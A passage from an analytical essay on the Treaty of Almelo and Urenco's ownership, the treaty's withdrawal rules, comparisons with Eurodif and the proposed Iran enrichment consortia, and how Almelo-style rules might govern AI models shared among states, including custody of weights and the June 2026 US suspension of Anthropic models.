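The economics ministry, Urenco and both utilities declined to comment. The claim that the money is for Urenco is fairly safe, because three newsrooms reported it from their own sources and nobody denied it. The British request and the American interest are less certain. taz also reports both, but only as something people in Berlin were apparently saying, so its report may not be independent confirmation. "Interest from the United States" could mean anything from a casual enquiry to a firm offer.

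Parliament has since passed the budget by 316 votes to 260, with spending of €556 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt*. The committee's version had come to €560.92 billion, according to the investors' website AktienCheck in *Bundeshaushalt 2027*. The section containing the item had already gone to a vote without debate on 27 November, according to Müller (2026) in *Etats der Bundesschuld und der Allgemeinen Finanzverwaltung*.

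The missing €5 billion seems to have come from the budget for green power, not from the Urenco money. In the last week the coalition cut that budget from €16.5 billion to €11.52 billion, according to Hansen (2026), in *Koalition will Stromversorger zur Weitergabe der Steuersenkung verpflichten*. The €4.98 billion saved accounts for practically the whole difference, so the €4 billion for Urenco is probably still there. It allows the government to buy but does not oblige it to.

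The €4 billion is also not an agreed price. If Germany spent all of it on the shares, that would value Urenco at €12 billion. Dividends on the German third were €100 million for 2025, so it would take 40 years at that rate to earn the money back. Urenco's orders are growing and dividends may rise, but a government that only wanted a financial return could find easier ways to get one.

The reported American interest does not fully explain the purchase either. Germany could have vetoed an American buyer in the Joint Committee without spending anything. But a veto would have left the shares with two companies that wanted to sell them, and Berlin would have had to refuse an ally openly, perhaps more than once. A purchase avoids both problems. Reuters' sources gave a broader motive, that Germany wants more influence in Europe's nuclear deterrence. Another Reuters story, *L'Allemagne lorgne sur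 les participations de RWE et E.ON*, cites *Die Welt*'s impression that Berlin wanted to stay involved in nuclear technology for geopolitical reasons.

Britain's request for help with submarine fuel makes that kind of influence more valuable. As an owner, Germany could vote on Urenco's investments and have a say in how the company uses its half of ETC. It would still have no right to its own nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1990 agreement that opened the way to German reunification rule out. Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo also binds Germany, whoever owns the shares.

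German politicians disagree about the plan. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat who works on foreign and defence policy, welcomed it in *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026). Mona Neubaur, the Green minister who oversees nuclear safety in North Rhine-Westphalia, told taz that she was stunned. She thinks supporting a shift from energy to military use goes against Germany's energy and security interests.

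If the purchase goes through, the three treaty governments will own all of Urenco. Germany, like its partners, will then earn dividends from exports that it must also judge as a supervisor.

### Amendment, withdrawal and termination

A change of owner does not change the treaty. An amendment needs the consent of all three governments. Under Article XIII, it takes effect 30 days after the Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's official papers, has heard from all of them. Article XIV required a review if Britain joined Euratom, but no article required one when it left.

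Now that the treaty has been in force for more than ten years, Article XV allows any of the three states to withdraw on one year's written notice. A withdrawing state does not have to give a reason, whereas one leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The parties must "promptly" negotiate the consequences of a withdrawal, but it takes effect at the end of the year even if they have not reached an agreement.

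The three states can also end the treaty together at any time under Article XVI, but they must then conclude a protocol that disposes of the assets and liabilities. The published treaty contains no formula for this, and the article does not specify whether each country keeps the plant on its soil, whether the owners sell everything and divide the money, or who may go on using the designs. In 1970 there was little to divide, and the governments could not have known how the plants would grow. They may also have found it easier to sign a treaty that left the question open.

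Article XVII requires the parties to make "appropriate provision" for continued secrecy, the promises about nuclear weapons and safeguards after a withdrawal or termination. Until they do, Articles V, VI and VII stay in force, together with the arrangements made under them. A government that leaves therefore cannot escape these duties by dragging out the negotiations, but there is no similar rule for property.

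### A host leaves with a plant on its soil

The Netherlands has the largest of the three European plants and a centrifuge factory in the same town. If it gave notice on 1 March 2027, it would remain a party, with its legal position unchanged, until 1 March 2028. During that year, the Dutch representative would still sit in the Joint Committee and could still veto exports, which would give the Netherlands some leverage in the exit talks.

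| Rule | After the Dutch exit |
|---|---|
| Secrecy, weapons promises and safeguards (Articles V to VII) | Continue until the governments agree on replacements |
| Joint Committee (Article II) | The Netherlands loses its vote |
| Ban on separate commercial enrichment, and claim to supply (Article III) | Both end for the Netherlands |
| Limits on the use of shared information (Article IV) | Article XVII does not preserve them |
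| Arbitration (Article VIII) | Article XVII does not preserve it |

The Dutch government still has to protect British and German secrets, and it may not use anything from the collaboration to acquire a bomb. Article VII also remains in force, so British and German officials could argue that they may still visit Almelo to check that the safeguards work. The Netherlands has separate obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Euratom, and it remains in the Treaty of Cardiff unless it leaves that as well.

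The omission of Article IV is awkward because that article restricts what a government may do with information from its partners, while the secrecy rules mainly restrict who may see it. The Netherlands could claim that it may now use a German design in a Dutch national plant as long as it keeps the design secret. Germany would reply that, under general treaty law, leaving a treaty does not cancel rights and duties that arose while it applied. The companies could also sue over their patents and know-how. If the governments could not agree, Germany probably could no longer insist on arbitration.

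If the Netherlands withdrew, it would physically keep nearly everything at Almelo. The cascades, the factory, the paper files and the stored depleted uranium are all on Dutch territory, most of the staff presumably live nearby, and the machines would run for years without help. But withdrawal would not transfer ownership. The plant would still belong to Urenco's Dutch operating company, and through it to all the shareholders, and ETC would still own its factory. Much of the uranium on the site is there for customers, and under the Euratom treaty the enriched part formally belongs to Euratom. To take over the plant, the Dutch government would have to buy it, or pass a law to expropriate it and pay compensation.

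The departure also makes the Netherlands foreign territory under Article II. If Gronau's engineers wanted to send new centrifuge data to Almelo, Britain and Germany would have to approve the transfer in the committee, just as they would for a customer in Brazil. The two governments could use this power to slow down the Dutch plant indirectly, but they would probably be careful because they need the factory at Almelo for their own new machines.

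The governments and companies would then have to negotiate over the plant, the shares, the know-how, the secret files and the unfinished orders. They would also have to decide who pays for the depleted uranium and the eventual dismantling. Money would be difficult enough. As a rough illustration, take the €12 billion valuation and assume that a plant's value depends only on its capacity. Urenco's four plants can do 17,500 tonnes of separative work a year, and Almelo accounts for 5,100 of them:

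$$\frac{5{,}100}{17{,}500} \times 12 \approx 3.5$$

Almelo would be worth about €3.5 billion and the Dutch third of the company €4 billion. The Netherlands could give up its shares, take the plant and ask for another €500 million. Germany, with the smaller plant at Gronau, could ask for about €1.5 billion on the same terms. All three countries would have something to claim because they jointly own the plant in New Mexico, which is outside their territory. In a real negotiation, the age of the machines, the orders and the cost of the waste would change these figures, and the parties would argue about each of them.

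If they never agreed, Urenco would still own Almelo, and the Dutch state would still own a third of Urenco. The state would have given up its veto, but it could start its own commercial centrifuge business if the Treaty of Cardiff allowed it. That is a bad trade for a government worried mainly about exports, which may be one reason no state has ever given notice.

A British exit would be more worrying for non-proliferation. Article VI does not expressly stop Britain from making uranium for warheads in a plant outside Urenco, and after an exit Britain could take over Capenhurst and use it for that purpose. The partners could object that Britain had done this to evade the ban that applies to Urenco, but they might no longer have access to an arbitrator, and would then have to persuade Britain itself.

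## How Urenco compares with other shared enrichment schemes

Urenco's closest counterpart is Eurodif, a company that France and four other countries founded in 1973. The Urenco partners pooled their centrifuge technology, and each ended up with a plant. France kept Eurodif's technology and its only plant, while the other shareholders paid for a share of the fuel. In 2005 an IAEA expert group concluded that both arrangements had worked. In 2025 and 2026 Iranian, American and Gulf officials suggested several versions of a regional consortium that would include Iran, but none has been created.

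### Four tests for a shared plant

In June 2004, four months after Khan's confession, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether countries could share sensitive nuclear plants instead of each building their own. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, describes the wider debate as largely a response to the fear that more and more countries would acquire the technology. The group's report, IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), judges a scheme mainly by whether it prevents the spread of weapons and whether it guarantees supply. In practice this comes down to four tests:

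1. **Weapons.** Could a partner divert uranium, seize the plant, or use it as cover for a secret one?
2. **Knowledge.** Could a partner or its staff learn how to build the machines?
3. **Supply.** Will a partner that gives up its own plant still get fuel when politics change?
4. **Commerce.** Can the enterprise pay its way for decades?

It is hard for a shared enrichment scheme both to prevent diversion and to keep the technology from spreading. The experts assumed that a multinational staff makes diversion less likely, unless the nationalities collude. But people who know a plant well enough to notice something wrong can also take that knowledge home. The report lists four levels of access to technology, from full access to none. Urenco's founders had full access, while Eurodif's foreign shareholders had none.

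The site also matters, because a host new to the technology gains trained staff, suppliers and an innocent explanation for traces of enriched uranium, all of which would help it hide a second plant.

| Scheme | Site | Who holds the technology | What the other partners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Each founding state, and later the United States | The founders, now through ETC | Votes, dividends and a claim to supply |
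| Eurodif | France | France | Dividends and a share of the fuel |
| Angarsk centre | Russia | Russia | Enrichment services |
| Iran's plan, May 2025 | Iran | Iran, with some access for its neighbours | Low-enriched uranium |
| American plan, May 2025 | Outside Iran, if Washington had its way | Unclear | Fuel for civilian use |

### Eurodif: fuel without know-how

Eurodif's plant at Tricastin used gaseous diffusion, and only France knew how to make the porous barriers for it. Each partner invested in proportion to the share of the product it wanted. The IAEA experts thought this design had more potential than Urenco as a model for non-proliferation, because the other partners had no access to the technology. France already had nuclear weapons, so nobody had to worry that hosting the plant would help it acquire them.

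The other shareholders depended heavily on France. When diffusion became outdated, they could vote on whether to replace it, but they had no access to a detailed technical assessment of the alternatives and had to trust France's assessment. According to the experts' figures, diffusion needed about 3,000 megawatts of electricity, the output of three large reactors, to produce 10 million SWU a year.

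Eurodif's partners also had to take and pay for their share of the output whether they needed it or not. Italy had signed up for 23% of the output, but built fewer reactors than it had planned and tried to renegotiate. As Italy and Iran reduced their participation, the French share grew and the scheme became less multinational. The experts concluded that a shared plant needs a sound economic case just as a national one does.

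### What happened to Iran's stake

Sweden was one of Eurodif's original partners but soon sold its 10% to Iran, according to the Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*. Under agreements of February 1975, Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion and the French state guaranteed repayment. Court of Cassation (France)'s *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Socit Eurodif* (1989) sets out these terms. Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a joint company with the French. It owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran had

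$$0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10$$

or 10% of the capital, with a right to 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

In June 1979, a few months after the revolution, Iran's new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. It had already stopped paying its bills. Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and persuaded a Paris court to freeze the money that France owed Iran, provisionally nine billion francs. Iran pleaded state immunity. An appeal court agreed in 1982, but France's Court of Cassation overturned that decision two years later, ruling that a state can lose its immunity over funds set aside for a commercial activity. In March 1989 the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's last appeals, and the money stayed frozen.

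France and Iran settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion, including interest. If France had repaid it all in a single payment at the end, the interest would have been about 3% a year, while American prices rose roughly two-and-a-half-fold over the same period. By then Iran wanted enriched uranium again and demanded delivery under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. According to the Arms Control Association, Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

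Iran kept its shares in Sofidif but hardly any rights. According to a French foreign ministry briefing from April 2007, reprinted in Bassam Tayara's Arabic article *حصة إيران في شركة تخصيب فرنسية وراء تصلب فابيوس؟*, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran was still entitled to dividends, but France was blocking them under United Nations sanctions. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* puts the French group's holding in Sofidif at 60% at the end of 2025, and Iran presumably still has the other 40%.

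Iranian officials cite this history as proof that they cannot rely on foreign fuel, but they are only half right, because Iran itself cancelled the deliveries and stopped paying in 1979. When it later wanted the uranium after all, it got none, despite owning a tenth of the company. Urenco's partners are formally better protected, because the Treaty of Almelo obliges the joint companies to do their best to fill their orders, whereas only French law governed Eurodif's operations.

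Eurodif did well on the first two tests, because Iran got neither a plant nor any knowledge of diffusion from it. Iran's centrifuge designs came from Khan. But Eurodif failed Iran on supply, and Iran has used that failure ever since to justify enriching at home. A scheme that keeps technology away from a partner may therefore do less for non-proliferation than it seems if the partner stops trusting it to deliver fuel.

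### Angarsk

Russia used much the same design for the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia, which it set up with Kazakhstan in 2007. Armenia and Ukraine joined later. Members buy into a company that gives them access to enrichment services but not to the technology, which Russia keeps. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) therefore lists the centre under assurance of supply. Russia also stores a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk for countries whose normal supplier has cut them off for political reasons, and the IAEA decides which countries qualify.

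The reserve is an improvement on Eurodif, but it would offer little reassurance to a customer in a dispute with Russia, because the emergency fuel is stored in Siberia. Before the centre opened, Russia offered Iran a joint venture on Russian soil if Iran gave up enrichment at home. Iran sent mixed signals and went on building its own plants.

### What the IAEA experts said about Urenco

The IAEA experts' main argument for Urenco was that it had kept politics and business apart, and they thought this separation had never disrupted operations. They also thought that strong oversight and dividing expertise among the countries made it harder for one partner to break away. They call breaking away "extremely difficult" in their summary, but only "more difficult" in the body of the report. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because the experts also accepted that a country leaving the treaty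 could keep its existing plant running.

The division of expertise is also more recent than the treaty. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco was a partnership of three national companies, and each country could design, make and run centrifuges by itself. Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany only after a reorganisation in 1993. So for its first two decades, a partner that wanted to enrich uranium independently would have had most of what it needed.

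The partners found it hard to share even the business. They had meant to develop one centrifuge together, but in 1974 they let each country continue with its own. They had also planned to invest equally in every plant, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and later 90%. Urenco eventually brought all the plants back under single ownership. The experts listed these difficulties of international management among the drawbacks of building a joint plant. Another was that people from several countries would learn the technology.

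Still, Urenco has lasted, which was not guaranteed. Eurochemic, a company that 13 European countries set up in 1959 to reprocess reactor fuel, ran its plant in Belgium for only nine years. It depended on many governments for money and decisions, while its members preferred to build their own industries. Urenco, by contrast, has nearly tripled its capacity since the experts reported, from 6 million to 17.5 million SWU a year.

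The experts recommended the Urenco model for partners that had each already developed the technology, and the Eurodif model where most had not. They regarded IAEA safeguards and export controls as the main defence against proliferation, with shared plants as a complement. One reason is that a country could own a third of a large commercial plant and still hide a small one of its own. According to the report, enough centrifuges to make the material for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room.

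### The proposals for a consortium with Iran

In 2015, academics proposed turning Iran's enrichment programme into a multinational one as a way to manage what would happen when the limits in that year's nuclear deal expired. The idea came up again ten years later in talks between Iran and the United States.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement, in Oman on 11 May 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Iran would enrich uranium to low levels and export it to its partners for civilian use. Iran International, citing The New York Times, reports that inspectors would be on site and that the arrangement, unlike the 2015 deal, would be permanent. Tehran saw the plan as a concession because its neighbours would gain access to Iranian know-how,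 according to The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025).

By the tests above, this was a poor deal for the other side. The plant would have stayed in the country whose intentions were in doubt, and two more states would have gained some knowledge of centrifuges. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States denied the two sides had discussed a joint venture in Oman. It was also unclear whether the Gulf states wanted one, and the Emirates had promised Washington not to enrich uranium (Israel Hayom, 2025).

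On 31 May the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written offer that adopted an Omani idea for a regional enrichment consortium. The IAEA and the United States would monitor the consortium, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). Washington wanted the plant outside Iran, but the offer did not make its location clear. Iran could have continued enriching at low levels while its partners built the new facilities, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*.

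An Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one abroad was "certainly doomed to fail" (*Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). Omani and Saudi officials suggested a shared plant in the Gulf, apparently on an island, Middle East Eye reported. An island might have eased the dispute over the site, but some country's law and police would still have had to apply there. On 4 June, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called an end to enrichment inside Iran "out of the question", according to *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025). Israel attacked Iran nine days later, and the United States then bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

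Richard Nephew, a former American deputy envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson warned in the Washington Institute paper that a consortium would mostly be a way to save face. They argued that any enrichment plant inside Iran would create a path to a bomb, whoever ran it, because Iran could seize it. Foreign staff would not prevent a seizure and might become hostages. Nephew and Clawson therefore argued that Washington should judge the number and quality of centrifuges as if the consortium did not exist. They also saw no need for the fuel, since the region's reactors already had suppliers or were still a long way off.

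Their argument is convincing against a plant in Iran but weaker against one elsewhere, which Iran could not simply take over. A foreign plant, though, would have returned Iran to its position in Eurodif, where it owned a share of the company but had no control over deliveries. The American offer seems to have contained little that would make Iran trust a promise of deliveries again.

The idea surfaced again in February 2026, though accounts conflict. *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga*, from the Vietnamese outlet Tiền Phong, reports that Iranian officials suggested pausing enrichment for up to three years and forming a regional consortium to make fuel plates. VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*, relaying The Guardian, cites Iranian sources who said nobody had raised a consortium, and Araghchi denied offering a pause. The United States and Israel attacked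 Iran on 28 February (Sputnik, *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium*, 2026).

Since then, discussion has focused more on Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium than on a future plant. In April, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, Ali Nikzad, claimed that a consortium with the United States and Saudi Arabia had been going to dilute 450 kilograms of it inside Iran, but that the Americans had backed out. Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026) gives only his side. By late September, Iran was offering to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party, according to unnamed sources in Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). But Iran's security chief has also insisted that no enriched uranium will leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief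 Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

### How much credit the treaty deserves

Urenco's supporters can point out that no diversion of nuclear material from its plants to weapons has been publicly reported in half a century. The treaty gave Britain and the Netherlands a say in the plans of West Germany, which could have enriched uranium by itself, and officials and engineers from several countries have watched each other's work ever since. No partner has left, and because the company is profitable, the partners have little reason to enrich uranium separately. A ban on enrichment would have been hard to enforce on West Germany for that long, and a purely national plant would have had no foreign partners overseeing it.

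Critics reply that uranium was the wrong thing to watch, because knowledge leaked through Khan and reached Pakistan, Iran and Libya. On this view, the treaty may have guarded against weapons programs in two friendly democracies that had no intention of building weapons, while the partnership helped less friendly states toward them. Urenco also needed foreign sales to justify its plants, which made two of the three governments impatient with the third's conditions in the dispute over Brazil. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were already NATO allies under the same American protection, so their success in sharing a plant is weak evidence that Iran and Saudi Arabia could do the same.

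The clean record on diversion does not settle this argument, because other things besides the treaty would have produced it. Germany and the Netherlands are also parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are under American protection, and have had Euratom and IAEA inspectors in their plants. Japan has no partners in its national enrichment plant, but the plant is under IAEA safeguards, the country is allied with the United States, and there is no known diversion there either.

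A rough calculation shows how little the record can tell us. Suppose that without the treaty each of the two non-nuclear partners would have had a chance $q$ of diverting material in any given year. The chance that neither would have done so in 50 years is

$$(1-q)^{100}$$

If $q$ were 1%, the chance of a clean record without the treaty would be about 37%. A treaty that ruled out diversion completely would have made a clean record certain, or about 2.7 times as likely. If $q$ were 0.1%, which seems more plausible for close allies under inspection, the chance without the treaty would be 90%, and fifty years of good behaviour would be almost no evidence that the treaty mattered. These values of $q$ are invented, but any low value would make the clean record weak evidence. The fact that no partner has withdrawn is also weak evidence, since allies with a profitable company had little reason to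 leave.

Cases where the partnership changed what somebody could do are better evidence. The treaty helped the Dutch win stricter plutonium terms for Brazil, which was a modest effect. The partnership also gave Khan access to a German design, which was much more serious. The evidence from Urenco's first decade that bears most directly on the partnership therefore favours the critics. The supporters' best evidence is from after 1993, when the division of work made each country depend on the others for new machines. That dependence gives each partner a reason to stay besides goodwill, but it is untested because no Urenco government has yet turned hostile to the others. One partner in Eurodif did turn hostile, and it soon got nothing from its share.

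## What the treaty's rules would do for AI shared among host states

Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that groups of governments develop advanced AI together. Such a group would have to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Rules like those of the Treaty of Almelo would give each partner a veto over sending the weights abroad. The rules would do much less to stop a host state from using its own copy for military purposes, and its partners might not find out.

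### Proposals for developing AI jointly

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do almost any work people can do. Many international initiatives on AI safety at the time relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the consortium among several proposals for more concrete agreements.

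People often call a joint project of this kind a "CERN for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers CERN a poor model, along with the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station. These scientific projects include rival states and have little military use, while the most capable AI has many military uses. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model, which the United States developed with allies and Lockheed Martin. The allies belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get their aircraft. In Belfield's version for AI, the American government, its allies and the leading companies would train models together at one well-guarded site.

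*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies without the United States or China. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A smaller country can therefore buy foreign systems and become dependent, or do without and fall behind. The paper's precedents are CERN, Airbus, ITER, the Human Genome Project and Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members. The founders would decide later whether each member gets a licence for the models or a central body runs them for everyone.

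Intelsat is also the main precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author does not plan to develop further. It proposes nine founding members, including all three Urenco states. It includes Britain because Britain already shares intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands and Germany because the chip industry depends on them. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

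Under Forethought's plan, votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52%, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these decisions but would need five other founders' consent to pass them. Under Almelo, each state has one vote and a veto. That suited three countries that each had a working centrifuge, but the United States would have little reason to accept it while it owns most of the computers.

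Urenco is not among the precedents that Belfield, Abecassis and colleagues or Forethought list, so the comparison that follows does not come from them.

### Three ways to hold the weights

The partners could give every host a full copy of the weights. None of the proposals clearly recommends this, although the licences that Abecassis and colleagues mention could amount to it. The partners could instead keep the weights in one country and let the others use the model over a network, which would fit Belfield's single site. Or they could divide control so that no host can run the model alone.

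Forethought chooses the third option, if it proves technically feasible. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The note does not specify a method, but the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable one in 1979. Suppose there are three hosts and any two should be able to unlock the model. The project encrypts the weights with a secret number $s$, picks a random number $a$ and calculates

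$$f(x) = s + ax \pmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number. The hosts receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$ respectively. Two points determine a line, so the first two hosts can combine theirs to recover the secret:

$$2f(1) - f(2) = 2(s + a) - (s + 2a) = s$$

A host with only one point learns nothing about $s$, because every value is still possible. If the partners want to require all three to agree, they can use a curve that takes three points to determine.

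This controls who can unlock the model but not who can copy it afterwards. A data centre normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the country where it stands could copy them. The partners could avoid this by never putting the weights together, with each host running one part of the model and passing its results to the next. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a circuit of 1,500 kilometres would add at least 7.5 milliseconds for each word or piece of a word. An answer of 1,000 pieces would take at least 7.5 seconds longer, which many users could tolerate. Any host could stop the model by switching off its part.

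| Custody | Nearest case in enrichment | Who can run the model alone? | If one host drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy in every host | Urenco's European plants | Every host | The others continue |
| One host, access for the rest | Eurodif | The host | If it is the host, the others lose the model |
| Split, any two of three | None | Nobody | The other two can continue if they have enough computers |

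Giving every host state a full copy of the model is closest to Urenco's practice, because Britain, Germany and the Netherlands each have a plant that could run for years without the others. But since 1993 they have depended on each other for new centrifuges. An AI partnership could do the same by giving each host the current model but requiring the partners to train its successor together.

The evidence on training across several countries is encouraging but limited. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes projects that one organisation coordinates across many sites, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from projects in which many parties contribute computers, such as INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. The paper gives only a question mark as its example of several parties putting their computers in one place, which is roughly what a shared site like Belfield's would involve.

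*Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that methods for training across distant sites have matured rapidly since 2023 and now allow data centres in different countries to train the same model. However, nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models. Some obstacles are legal, and *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends that the European Union harmonise its rules on permits and grid connections and clarify how data protection law applies when training data cross borders.

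Training in several countries does not by itself split control. In the usual method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates. Three hosts that trained a model this way would each end up with all the weights. To split control, they would have to plan for it from the start, and perhaps accept slower training.

### The American order of June 2026

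A recent American decision shows the risk of relying on access to a model in another country. On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that it made no exception for allies. Because it was hard to restrict use by nationality, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

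According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, European organisations including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Mythos 5 earlier that month. They could use it to find flaws in important software before attackers did. The two researchers point out that Europe's strongest tool for this work came from a private company and that a foreign government could withdraw it at will.

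The American government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also conclude that the stated reason was exaggerated.

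The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department can use this law to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. It had often done so for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order stretched technology-transfer rules to cover the use of a model.

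Some "trusted" American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, before foreign users did, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

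A treaty modelled on Almelo would probably not have prevented the American order. It would have obliged the joint company to do its best to supply customers in the partner countries, but the company would still have had to obey the law where it operated, and the Joint Committee has no vote on that law. The partners would have been safe from the order only if they had been able to run the model outside the United States. Users of Mythos 5 lost access the same day, whereas a state cut off from new centrifuges has years to find a replacement.

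The ban on foreign staff would hurt an international project even more than a private company, since many of the project's engineers would come from partner countries. The treaties on Urenco's technology avoid some of this trouble by specifying in advance who may see which secrets. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee that cleared staff from all partner countries keep their access while the partners discuss a security problem.

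There is also a good argument for letting a host act alone, because waiting for a committee to agree unanimously could have been dangerous if the flaw in Fable 5 had been serious. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as they follow a transparent legal process. A joint project could let any host suspend the model immediately for, say, 14 days, then require its partners' agreement to keep it off. That would let a host respond to an emergency without letting it cut off its partners indefinitely.

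### One host wants the model for military cyber work

Suppose that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands jointly own an AI model under a treaty that copies Almelo, with the model in place of the centrifuge. Each country has a full copy of the weights. The British armed forces want to use theirs to break into an adversary's military networks, and the other two governments object. This hypothetical case resembles Britain's request for Urenco's help with submarine fuel.

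The unanimity rule would not by itself let Germany and the Netherlands block the British plan, because the committee decides whether equipment and information may leave the treaty states, and the British would be running their own copy in Britain. Similarly, the International Panel on Fissile Materials says that the governments can attach conditions when they supply centrifuges to an outsider, as they did with the United States, but that the treaties give the committees no explicit power to do so for a member.

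Britain would need its partners' consent to give the model to the United States. It might also need consent to send a copy to its own base in Cyprus, because Article XI, in the text published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, applies the treaty only to Great Britain and Northern Ireland. But the model could attack computers abroad by sending commands over the internet while its weights stayed in Britain.

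A jointly funded programme to train the model for cyber work would also need the committee's approval. But Britain could pay for the additional training on its own, and this would cost far less than making the original model. The duty to offer new research to the joint company before anyone else covers only research with commercial aims.

Germany and the Netherlands would have a better argument under Article IV, which limits what a government may do with information it receives from the others. For submarine fuel, this rule covers centrifuge designs but not necessarily finished machines. An AI model consists entirely of information, so the rule could cover the model itself. If the joint company had trained the model in Britain, Britain might reply that nobody had transferred it there. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this by covering information that a government receives "or holds"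 as a result of the collaboration. Even then, Britain could keep the dispute out of arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

**Prosecution.** If a British employee of the joint company secretly gave German training methods to the military project, only Britain could prosecute, just as only the Netherlands could prosecute Khan. Khan's spying embarrassed the Dutch government, but the British government might itself have asked for the material. Britain would still have to tell Germany about the breach, though the officials responsible for reporting it might have approved the transfer.

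If the attack passed through computers in the Netherlands, the Dutch police might be able to open their own investigation under Dutch computer crime law. But most of the evidence would be in Britain, and British officials could claim immunity for official acts. The partners would learn little unless the treaty gave their investigators access to witnesses and records, which Almelo does not do.

**Peaceful use.** Article VI of Almelo bans specific products and uses, mainly nuclear explosives. An AI treaty modelled on it might ban helping anyone to make biological weapons, but that ban would not cover the British cyber operation. The Treaty of Washington's wording, "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", would help the objectors much more, since breaking into a military network is hard to describe as peaceful.

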